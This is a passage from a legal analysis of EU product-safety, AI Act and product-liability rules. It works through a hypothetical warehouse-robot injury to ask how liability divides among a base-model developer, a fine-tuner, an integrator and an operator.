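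Two of the design rules apply closely to the warehouse accident. The manufacturer, here the integrator, must set the limits of the safety functions in its own risk assessment, including the speed limit near people. It must also prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. If typing "without stopping" can make the robot hit someone, the integrator has arguably failed in this second duty. It could reply that a prompt is a work instruction, not a setting. That is plausible for a single command such as "clear aisle four", but a standing prompt governs every task, so it is hard to distinguish from a rule.

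The Machinery Regulation also requires certain records. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. It must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and each entry must remain available for five years after the upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, the control system must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, but these data must be kept for only one year after collection.

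These records would help show which safety software was running and whether someone had changed the speed limit. They might not include the camera images, the prompt or the model's movement command. Both logs exist only so that manufacturers can show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives neither the injured worker nor the other companies a right to see them. If a worker first consults a lawyer after 13 months, the decision data may be gone.

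Industry groups asked to postpone the rules on software evidence and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. The ETUC strongly opposed the request, and the July amendment left the January date unchanged.

### What the operator must do

Employers have safety duties whether or not Article 26 applies. A 1989 EU directive requires them to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, assess the risks and train their staff. Another, from 2009, requires them to choose suitable equipment and maintain it. National laws put both into effect. The AI Act also allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

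The warehouse operator should therefore have assessed what the robot might do with the words "without stopping" before using them in a prompt where people work. The manufacturer's declaration of compliance does not replace this assessment, because the manufacturer doesn't know the aisle, the shift pattern or the prompt.

### Robots still under the AI Act

Toys and medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 25, can apply to a toy robot or a surgical robot from 2 August 2028. The product's manufacturer becomes the provider if it sells the AI system with the product under its own name. Robot models already on sale by then, including newly built units of those models, stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

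The Commission could limit Article 25 even here. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will limit because a Section A law offers at least equal protection. These limits may not lower the overall level of protection.

An industrial robot can also come under the full AI Act through Annex III, because the exemption for machinery covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). If the warehouse software also assigned tasks to employees based on their individual behaviour, that function would normally be high-risk, and its provider and deployer would have duties from 2 December 2027. The integrator could then have more duties under the Act for the task-assignment software than for the robot arm.

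### Is a robot's model a general-purpose AI model?

The exemption for machinery concerns AI systems and does not mention models, so a developer still has the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models even if its model ends up in an industrial robot. These models display significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives Google's Gemini as an example. Google DeepMind's robot planner is built on a Gemini model, so that base model clearly belongs in this category.

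A VLA that outputs only movements is harder to classify. It could meet the legal definition, because folding shirts, sorting parcels and fetching cans are distinct tasks and the definition does not require language. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test that combines a computing threshold with the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. A model that outputs only motor commands fails this test, although the guidelines allow exceptions for models that are still general.

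Whether a VLA counts as general-purpose may depend on the word "competently". The case is strong for a VLA that handles many jobs on several robots without further training. It is weaker for one that, like Google DeepMind's on-device model, needs new recordings before it works well on a new robot. The warehouse developer markets its model as general, so it would be awkward for the company to tell a regulator that the model is narrow.

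If the model is general-purpose, the developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give companies that build the model into AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This last duty partly fills the gap left by Article 25, but it does not entitle the integrator to test access or help with an assessment. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform these companies, unless their models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale.

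Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the code under which a developer assigns responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. These roles divide work within the developer's organisation, so they do not settle what the developer owes the integrator. One worker's injury would not be a systemic risk, though the flaw that caused it might be if thousands of robots shared it.

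## When does a fine-tuner answer for the model?

When one company fine-tunes another's model, the AI Act does not specify which company must carry out the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with a test based on computing power. Under product-safety and liability law, the test is instead whether someone has made a substantial modification, which depends mostly on how the change affects risk. A fine-tuner can therefore fall below the Commission's computing threshold and still have made a substantial modification.

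### The one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing as an indicator of such a change, so a fine-tuner counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If a fine-tuner works through the developer's cloud service, which of them counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

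If the fine-tuner does not know how much computing the developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This fallback is usually the lowest limit a fine-tuner could face. If the developer used 9 × 10²³ operations, for example, the true limit would be nine times the fallback. A developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

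The Commission's guidelines include a common estimate of training computing for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (mainly the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which software cuts the training data. For a robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, the amount of data needed to reach the lower fallback limit is

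D = (10²³ ÷ 3) ÷ (6 × 3.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

or about 1.7 trillion tokens. The formula is only approximate for a model that also processes images and movements, but the limit is so high that this hardly matters.

Google DeepMind's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Suppose a fine-tuner trains on 200 examples ten times over, and each example lasts 30 seconds, with 20 steps per second and 600 tokens per step. That makes 720 million tokens, and the limit for becoming a provider is more than 2,000 times higher. The fine-tuner would need almost half a million such examples to reach it.

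Some modifications are larger. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40 per cent of all the computing for OpenAI's o1 model, or two-thirds as much as the earlier stages. A company that trained a robot on that scale, by trial and error in a simulator, would be well over the limit. For now, though, the European Commission expects fine-tuners to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

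Fine-tuners that become providers have the usual duties only for their own changes and the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also take on the safety duties that apply to such models.

### Why computing is a poor measure of danger

The Commission calls training computing an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it is a worse one for physical danger. The amount of computing depends on how much data a company trains on, whatever the data show, so a minute of fast handling takes as much computing as a minute of slow handling. In the warehouse replays, replacing recordings made at ordinary speed with fast ones raised the number of collisions from 20 to 100 per 1,000, even with a safe prompt and a correct speed limit. If both sets of recordings are the same size, the one-third test gives the same result for both.

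A small amount of fine-tuning can also override many of a model's safeguards. Doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

The test has the advantage that a company can calculate the result before training, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. It is also a reasonable way to decide who must write documentation, which is most of what provider status requires here. But the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a fine-tuner below the limit can still be liable for an injury.

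### Three definitions of substantial modification

The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive each define "substantial modification" differently. Member states must put the Directive into national law by December 2026.

| Law | Which changes are substantial | Consequence for the company that made the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Changes to a high-risk system that its first assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's purpose | A provider's duties, including a new assessment |
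| Machinery Regulation | Physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that make certain new protective measures necessary | A manufacturer's safety duties |
| Product Liability Directive | Changes that the relevant safety rules treat as substantial; if those rules set no threshold, unforeseen changes to performance, purpose or type that also alter the hazard or increase the risk | Liability as a manufacturer, if the company acted outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the product or put it into service |

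All three definitions concern products already on the market. The warehouse fine-tuner trained the model before the integrator sold the robot, so it modified the developer's model but not the robot.

Under the AI Act, the fine-tuner has made no substantial modification. The Act's rule on becoming a provider through such a modification no longer applies to industrial robots, and the base model never went through an assessment that could serve as a baseline for the new version. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this missing baseline as a common problem for general-purpose systems.

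The Machinery Regulation does not apply to the fine-tuner either, because the integrator is the manufacturer of the whole robot, including its model. That could change if the fine-tuner sent its fast version as an update to robots already at work. The update would increase the risk of a collision, but it would count as a substantial modification only if the robot then needed a new guard or protective device that required changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A scanner that slows the arm near people would probably meet this condition. If engineers could remove the danger by retraining the model, the update might not be substantial, even if it had put many people at risk. The definition works better for physical changes, such as fitting a bigger blade, than for changes to a model's weights.

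An integrator can also plan for updates in its risk assessment. Updates within that plan are not substantial modifications, so the integrator remains the manufacturer responsible for them.

Of the three laws, the Product Liability Directive is the most likely to apply to the fine-tuner. For changes to the finished robot, the Machinery Regulation's threshold applies. But software is also a product under the directive, and the developer had put its model on the market before the fine-tuner changed it. If no safety law sets a threshold for such a model, the directive's own test applies. The fine-tuner changed the model's performance by making the robot move faster, which increased the risk. The developer surely foresaw that customers would fine-tune the model, but it may not have foreseen recordings that make a robot move fast near people. A court could well treat the fine-tuner as the manufacturer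 of the modified model.

A company that modifies a product is not liable for a defect in a part that its modification did not affect. This exemption makes sense for a machine with a new gripper and an old motor. But fine-tuning may change nearly all of a neural network's weights, so the fine-tuner could hardly identify a part it had left unchanged. Some methods train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but the two still produce each movement together.

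Hacker and Holweg propose a simpler rule, under which a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Using one definition for both laws would save companies and courts much argument. But they published the proposal before the July 2026 amendment, and that amendment left little in the AI Act for the directive to match for a warehouse robot.

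### Can a new prompt be a substantial modification?

The operator's standing prompt fits these definitions better in one respect, because the operator may have written it after the robot went on the market. A prompt is also a digital change, so the Machinery Regulation does not exclude it just because the weights stay the same.

CERRE lists revised system prompts (a model's standing instructions) that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect a high-risk system's compliance with the AI Act. It also describes an employer that uses the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Whether such a change is substantial depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote its initial assessment, and CERRE notes that vendors can choose this strategically. A robot integrator whose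 risk assessment allows for any system prompt keeps more of the responsibility, while one that permits only tested prompts can argue that the operator used a prompt the assessment didn't cover.

Hacker and Holweg generally regard changes to a system prompt as insubstantial, except when they introduce or amplify a major risk. Their examples, such as an instruction to produce hate speech, are easy to recognise from the wording. The risk from "without stopping" is harder to recognise because it depends on the rest of the robot. Adding those words causes few extra collisions in the safest robot, but hundreds in one that already has the other two faults.

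The warehouse robot's operator would probably not be treated as its manufacturer under either of the remaining laws, the Machinery Regulation and the Product Liability Directive. Deleting two words from the prompt would remove the added danger without any new guard or protective device, so the operator's change is unlikely to be substantial under the Machinery Regulation. The Product Liability Directive uses the same threshold for the robot, and it applies to the operator only if the operator also supplies the changed product or puts it into service. Rewriting the prompt of a robot already in use may not count as either. The operator can still be liable for carelessness.

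### Proposals for a better test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a modification could harm and how. A fine-tuner would become a provider if it exceeded the limit or if the review revealed a major risk. This would cover dangerous training runs that fall below the limit, but it would make it harder to predict whether a fine-tuner counts as a provider.

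The hybrid test may not cover the warehouse fine-tuner. Hacker and Holweg write that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, and recordings of skilled, fast handling fit that description. They also discuss a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving outdated instructions. They would leave that case to ordinary liability law, and would treat a company as a new model provider for such retrieval only if the consequences could be truly catastrophic. A careful review of the warehouse robot might still find a major risk, but the reviewer would have to ask where the robot will work, because the recordings don't show that.

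Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the fine-tuner is liable. If the original does so in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable, and both may be liable together if both contributed. This works well for a chatbot that anyone can question before and after fine-tuning. But a base model that cannot yet control the warehouse robot cannot make it hit anyone, so the comparison would always favour the developer.

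Their proposal for a voluntary store of unmodified models is more useful here. If a developer did not deposit its model, a new law could create a presumption that the fault was already in the original. The developer could rebut this with documents or by showing evidence confidentially to a neutral third party. Investigators would then be more likely to get the original model for a swap test, because withholding it could cost the developer money.

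Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, starts from the fine-tuner's control instead of a threshold. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes what a model does and where it can safely work, so the law should not treat it as ordinary use. Under this "capability reconfiguration liability", fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning and be separately liable for their data. They would answer for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, and would have to disclose risks and keep records.

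This describes the warehouse fine-tuner's position better than a computing limit does. Zhang identifies deployment mismatch as one risk, and recordings that are harmless behind a fence but dangerous in a shared aisle are a good example. Separate liability for data could also cover a set of recordings with no examples of slowing down for a person. The record-keeping duty would give investigators the files they need to repeat the training.

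Control is harder to use as a test when several companies have some of it. The fine-tuner chose the recordings, but the integrator decided to sell the robot for use near people and set its speed limit. The fine-tuner would have a strong defence if it had disclosed the speed of its recordings and warned against using the model near people, but a weak one if it knew about the shared aisle and kept quiet.

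CERRE is more worried about discouraging improvements. It recommends lists, based on real cases, of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, and wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from such a rule, are among the members that supported the series or contributed to it. The report's author alone is responsible for its views. CERRE also suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

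That check would suit the warehouse if it covered changes made by different companies. The three faults together cause far more collisions than their separate effects would suggest. CERRE describes the same difficulty in a hospital, where an update to one AI system can make two others less reliable even though nobody has changed them, but it does not settle who should then be responsible. For a robot, the integrator is the obvious candidate to run the check because it can test the combination before sale and after each update.

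### The case for the original developer

All these proposals move some responsibility towards the fine-tuner. But there is a good economic argument for leaving more of it with the developer, who knows the model best and can correct a fault once for everyone. Hacker and Holweg use this argument to defend regulating models that write computer code. They write that a safeguard at the source requires one company to act, while the alternative relies on a thousand companies downstream.

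The warehouse developer could train its model to slow down near people and test whether this survives fine-tuning on fast recordings. It could also supply recordings of safe behaviour for customers to mix with their own, or restrict how far customers may change the model. A small fine-tuner with 200 recordings may not know that it is erasing a safety habit, because it did not train that habit. The developer invites fine-tuning and profits from it, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee the practice.

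But the developer may never learn that a particular fine-tuning took place. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. If developers always had to pay, fine-tuners would also have less reason to check their recordings, and developers might allow fine-tuning only on their own servers.

A sensible division would hold the developer responsible for dangers that persist across many reasonable fine-tunings, and for failing to warn about dangers it knows fine-tuning can create. The fine-tuner would be responsible for dangers that its choice of data introduces. In the warehouse, the fine-tuner would therefore be responsible for the collisions that the fast recordings add. This does not clear the developer, because the engineers never tested another base model.

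## Whom can an injured person claim against under EU product liability law?

Under EU product liability law, an injured worker can claim the whole loss from the company that built the robot, whichever part was defective. The worker does not have to work out how much of the robot's movement came from the base model and how much from the fine-tuning. The rules are in the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive of 1985. Liability is strict, so the worker only has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them.

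The new rules cover products that first reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, and the 1985 rules continue only for products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the Official Journal in May 2026, closed this gap.

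A robot and its components may still fall under different rules because of their release dates. If an integrator sells a robot in 2027 with a base model from the summer of 2026, the new rules cover the robot, but the developer could argue that its model is too old for them. To keep the warehouse case simple, we can assume that the developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator all released their products after 8 December 2026.

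Only people, not companies, can be compensated for their losses under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The operator therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of broken shelving. The worker can recover the 1,000,000 euros to the extent that they consist of medical costs, lost income and similar losses, and national law cannot cap the sum. Whether the worker also receives money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

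### Software as a product and as a component

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The preamble adds that this is so whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The preamble does not bind courts as the articles do, but courts use it to interpret them.

Information is not a product, and the preamble gives e-books, media files and mere source code as examples. A set of robot recordings that one company sells to another is therefore probably outside the directive. A developer could argue, though weakly, that a file of weights is also information because it does nothing until another program runs it. The argument is weak because the weights determine what the robot does whenever that program runs, and the preamble lists AI systems as an example of software.

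The same software can also be a component, which is anything, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected to it. In the warehouse, the base model is a component of the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model is a component of the robot. The integrator is liable for a defective robot even if the defect came from a component it built in. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the robot defective.

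Both rules apply only if the component was added to the robot within the robot manufacturer's control. This means that the manufacturer added the component itself, or authorised or consented to someone else adding it. After the sale, the robot also stays within the integrator's control for as long as the integrator can supply updates.

An integrator does not consent to the use of another supplier's component just by offering an open interface, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. If the operator replaces the robot's planner with one from another supplier, without the integrator's involvement, the integrator is not liable for the new planner as a component. An injured person would have to claim against the planner's manufacturer. The integrator could still be liable for its own robot if it should have foreseen how such planners would affect the robot.

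### A base model on the developer's server

Some robots use a base model that runs on the developer's server. They send it camera images and receive movement commands or plans in return. The developer might argue that it provides a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such.

This defence would probably fail. Software in the cloud is a product, and the directive also treats a "related service" as a component, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The preamble gives the example of a voice assistant that people use to control other products, which is close to a model that turns spoken instructions into robot movements. If the robot cannot pick up boxes without the hosted model, and the integrator built the connection into the robot, the model is a component. No court has yet applied the new directive, so this is an interpretation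 of its text.

Hosting the model even weakens the developer's position in one respect. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within its control. If a developer changes its hosted model and thousands of robots move faster as a result, it cannot escape liability by showing that the previous version was safe. A developer that released its weights for download, and cannot change the copy inside the robot, has a better chance of showing that the defect came later, for example from fine-tuning.

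The company that provides the internet connection is not liable for the robot's safety. But a robot that keeps swinging its arm when the connection drops could be defective.

### Freely released weights

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Many developers let anyone download their models' weights, but this does not automatically put them outside the directive.

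Some of these models may not be open-source in the required sense. According to the preamble, the source code must be open, and the licence must let anyone run, study, change and redistribute the software. A licence that forbids certain uses or certain customers may not meet this condition. The preamble was written with ordinary programs in mind and does not define source code for a neural network. The term could cover only the program that runs the weights, or the training code and data as well.

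A release can be commercial even if the model is free, because the directive covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge". The directive probably doesn't cover a university that posts a model for other researchers. A company that gives a model away so that customers will buy its robots or rent its servers has a much weaker argument for being exempt, although the preamble does not mention this kind of business.

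If the exclusion did protect the warehouse developer, the worker would lose one possible defendant. The integrator would still be liable for a defective free model that it built into a robot for sale. The fine-tuner would also be liable if it sold a defective version of the model that it had fine-tuned.

### Is the prompt part of the robot?

The directive does not mention prompts. A standing prompt that the integrator delivers with the robot is best understood as part of the robot, like a factory setting. If the prompt's wording makes the robot unsafe, the robot is defective.

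An operator's prompt is text, and the exclusion of information suggests that it is not a product by itself. Design files for 3D printers and similar machines do count as products, because a machine can use them to make an object. A prompt telling a robot to clear an aisle also controls a machine, but it does not fall into this category because the robot makes no object from it.

The operator's prompt is therefore a use of the robot, and the court must consider whether the integrator should have foreseen it. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the mistakes users of machinery make when they lose concentration. Someone who types "without stopping" may only mean that the robot should not pause between boxes. An integrator that gives its customers a text box should expect instructions like this, so the prompt is a weak excuse if the robot injures someone by following it.

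In a middle case, the integrator checks and approves its customers' prompts. Approval might count as consent to a modification of the robot. The modified robot would then remain within the integrator's control, and the integrator could not easily argue that the danger arose only after the sale. Integrators that review prompts could therefore take on more liability than those that don't, although they should also have fewer accidents.

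### What makes each product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, how it interacts with other products, and whether it can learn after it is sold.

The warehouse robot is the easiest product to judge. People can expect a robot in a shared aisle to slow down or stop for a person, and the integrator set the speed limit too high for that. The integrator cannot use the learned model's unexpected behaviour as an excuse. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

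Whether the fine-tuned model is defective depends largely on how the fine-tuner presented it. If the fine-tuner advertised it for aisles shared with people, and not just for robots behind fences, the lack of any recordings of robots slowing down near people looks like a defect. A warning would help define the intended use, but warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The base model is the hardest to judge. If customers have to train it before it can control their robot, the public may not expect it to slow the robot near people before that training. The worker would need to identify a safety property that the base model should have had, such as a tendency to slow the robot near people that remains after ordinary fine-tuning. The developer would reply that no supplier offers such a model. That is relevant to what people can expect, but it is not decisive, since a whole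 industry can sell unsafe products.

If each model was safe for its stated purpose and only the combination was dangerous, the worker has a claim against the integrator alone.

### Getting the evidence

A worker who sues must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the worker then requests it, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting how many people see the training recordings. The defendant has a similar right to request evidence from the worker.

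Courts can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. Under the preamble, this evidence includes documents the company must create by compiling or sorting what it already holds. An integrator might therefore have to produce a dated list of every change to the speed limit. Ordering the developer to train a corrected base model for a swap test would go further, because it would require new evidence rather than a compilation of existing evidence.

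The largest gap concerns evidence held by the operator. Article 9 covers evidence held by defendants, and the preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the camera images and prompts are on the operator's server, a worker who sues only the integrator must rely on national rules to get them.

The worker has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable. The integrator has to keep any data on safety decisions for only one year and may lawfully delete it after that, so the worker's lawyer should ask straight after the accident for the records to be preserved. For most injuries, the right to claim also expires ten years after the product reached the market. If the injury took a long time to appear, the limit is 25 years.

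### Winning without knowing which layer failed

The worker bears the burden of proof, but Article 10 contains several presumptions that allow the court to treat a fact as established unless the defendant disproves it.

| What the worker shows | What the court presumes | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The integrator withholds the controller settings |
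| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Customers can change the robot's rules in a hazardous way |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The robot drives into a person in plain view of its cameras |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | A causal link | The speed limit is too high, and a fast arm injures someone |
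| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can tell from the weights why the model moved fast |

The second presumption connects product liability with safety law. Under the preamble, for example, a machine's lack of legally required logging equipment is a breach that leads to a presumption of defect, so an integrator cannot gain by building a robot that records nothing. The third presumption is less certain to apply here, because a robot that moves exactly as its controller allows may not be obviously malfunctioning. The preamble's example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, is much clearer.

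The fifth was drafted with machine learning in mind. The worker has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its design makes proof hard. The worker then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble contrasts this with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, but gives no percentage for "likely".

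The worker does not have to identify which layer failed when suing the integrator, because the product is the whole robot. The robot was less safe than people could expect whether the network failed to detect a person, the recordings used in training led the robot to move too fast, or the controller failed to limit its speed.

The replays support such a claim even if the operator blames only itself. If the engineers used the same variations for every robot, the reference versions of the fine-tuning and the controller would have prevented at least 740 of the 800 collisions (92.5 per cent) without any change to the prompt. These numbers do not show how to divide the loss between the fine-tuner and the integrator, but the worker does not need that division to make a claim.

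The presumptions help less against the suppliers. To win against the fine-tuner, the worker must show that the fine-tuned model was itself defective, or that one of the presumptions applies to it. The fast recordings increased the number of collisions in every comparison, which makes a causal link likely, but a model can contribute to an accident without being defective. The worker has no such comparison to use against the developer, because the engineers never replaced the base model. A worker who can only show that something in the robot was wrong will usually win only against the integrator.

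### The companies' defences

Article 11 gives companies a closed list of defences, which they must prove. The robot's speed limit was too high from the start, and the robot could already follow a prompt even when doing so endangered someone. This weakens the integrator's most obvious defence, that the robot became dangerous only when the operator rewrote the prompt. Having followed the law is a defence only if a legal requirement caused the defect.

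The fine-tuner can use a defence for component manufacturers, who are not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The fine-tuner could argue that the integrator ordered fast handling, or that the robot was dangerous only because of its speed limit.

An order for fast handling would be good evidence, especially if the integrator chose the recordings. The argument about the speed limit is less convincing because the robot still hit the worker in 300 of 1,000 replays with a correct limit. Ordinary recordings reduced this to 60. The directive does not specify what happens when a finished product's defectiveness is only partly due to its design.

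Under the development-risk defence, a company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a small fine-tuner cannot rely on the defence just because it had not read the research.

A tester can notice a fast movement without being able to explain it, so developers can't easily base this defence on the fact that no one can fully explain what happens inside a large network. Published experiments had already shown that harmless fine-tuning can make robots complete more dangerous tasks, and a few hundred simulated runs near a person would probably have revealed the warehouse problem. The defence would be more plausible for a rare failure that appears only under an unusual combination of light,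 objects and wording.

### One defendant for the whole sum

When several companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally. If the integrator, the fine-tuner and the developer are all liable, the worker can demand the full 1,000,000 euros from any one of them. The companies then work out among themselves how to share the loss.

The operator's prompt does not reduce what the integrator owes the worker, because under Article 13 a company remains fully liable when the defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage. However, a court may reduce or refuse the award if the worker was also at fault. If the court found the worker 10 per cent to blame for bending into the aisle, for example, the award might fall to 900,000 euros. The court might also find that the worker was not at fault, since bending down is an ordinary part of warehouse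 work.

No contract can limit this liability towards the injured person. If a developer's terms forbid use near people, a court may consider that ban when it decides what safety people could expect. But a term that excludes all damages has no effect on an injured worker's claim, even if the worker signed it.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the worker can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the worker can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two tasks such as storing, packing and dispatching the product. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules work well for physical products such as robot arms, but when a developer outside the EU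 offers a model directly over the internet, there may be no importer and nothing to store or dispatch, so the worker may have to pursue the developer abroad.

### Why the operator is usually outside the directive

A company that only uses a robot is not one of the "economic operators" that the directive makes liable. It counts as a manufacturer if it builds the robot for its own use or sells it under its own name. The warehouse operator did neither, and its prompt is probably not a substantial modification.

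Claims against the operator depend on national law, which the directive leaves unchanged. A delivery driver injured by the robot could usually sue the operator for carelessness. The operator's own employees are often covered instead by workers' compensation, which in many countries pays for injuries at work without proof of fault. In Germany, a statutory accident insurer pays, and the employee can generally sue the employer only if the employer caused the accident intentionally. In France, an employee can obtain more than the standard compensation by proving the employer's "inexcusable fault".

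Manufacturers can still face claims after such schemes have paid the worker. National law or a contract may transfer the worker's product claim to the insurer that paid, and the directive lets the insurer pursue it. An employer whose conduct looks worst may therefore face no lawsuit from the worker, while the integrator faces one from an insurer with its own engineers.

The European Commission once planned to make fault claims easier too. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The driver would still have had to prove that the operator was careless in writing "without stopping", that this had probably influenced the robot, and that the robot's movement caused the injury. The court could then have presumed the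 link between the prompt and the movement, which requires technical evidence to prove.

The proposal would have helped less with AI that is not high-risk, which may include the warehouse model. For such AI, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure rules would not have applied at all. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The Product Liability Directive offers similar help against manufacturers, so the withdrawal most hurts people who can claim only against an operator.

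### Where national law stands

Workers cannot sue directly under the Product Liability Directive. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) explains that each country must first put it into national law, by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

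Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Bundestag passed the German law on 8 October and that it was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but there was no government bill by 4 December.

If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its old product liability law stays in place. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive where they can, but a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company. The delay would affect the warehouse worker's claims against the developer and the fine-tuner more than the claim against the integrator, because the old law covers robots but may not cover software. The worker also could not rely on the new presumptions against anyone.

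The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, but it lets countries keep or introduce exceptions to the development-risk defence. Finland plans to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. If Finland goes ahead, an injured worker there would not have to argue about whether a model's developer could have discovered the defect.

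Other differences may conflict with the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the difficulties a claimant must face before the fifth presumption applies. Sweden's draft also omits mandatory safety requirements from its definition of a defect. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule under which distributors must prove that they were not at fault. Belgium's government acknowledges that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing procedure, so Belgian courts will have to order companies to produce evidence in unfamiliar ways. Until the Court of Justice rules on the Finnish and Swedish wording, a worker in Finland may benefit from the presumption in a case involving a neural network where a worker in Germany would not.

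## How do American and British courts divide fault?

Each of the fifty American states has its own injury law, so the rules for a worker injured by the warehouse robot would depend on the state. A jury usually decides what percentage of the fault belongs to each party. In some states those percentages determine how much money the worker receives, while in others they only affect how the companies later divide the payment among themselves. In Britain a judge sets the percentages, and only the worker's own carelessness reduces what the worker receives.

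### Why American workers sue the suppliers

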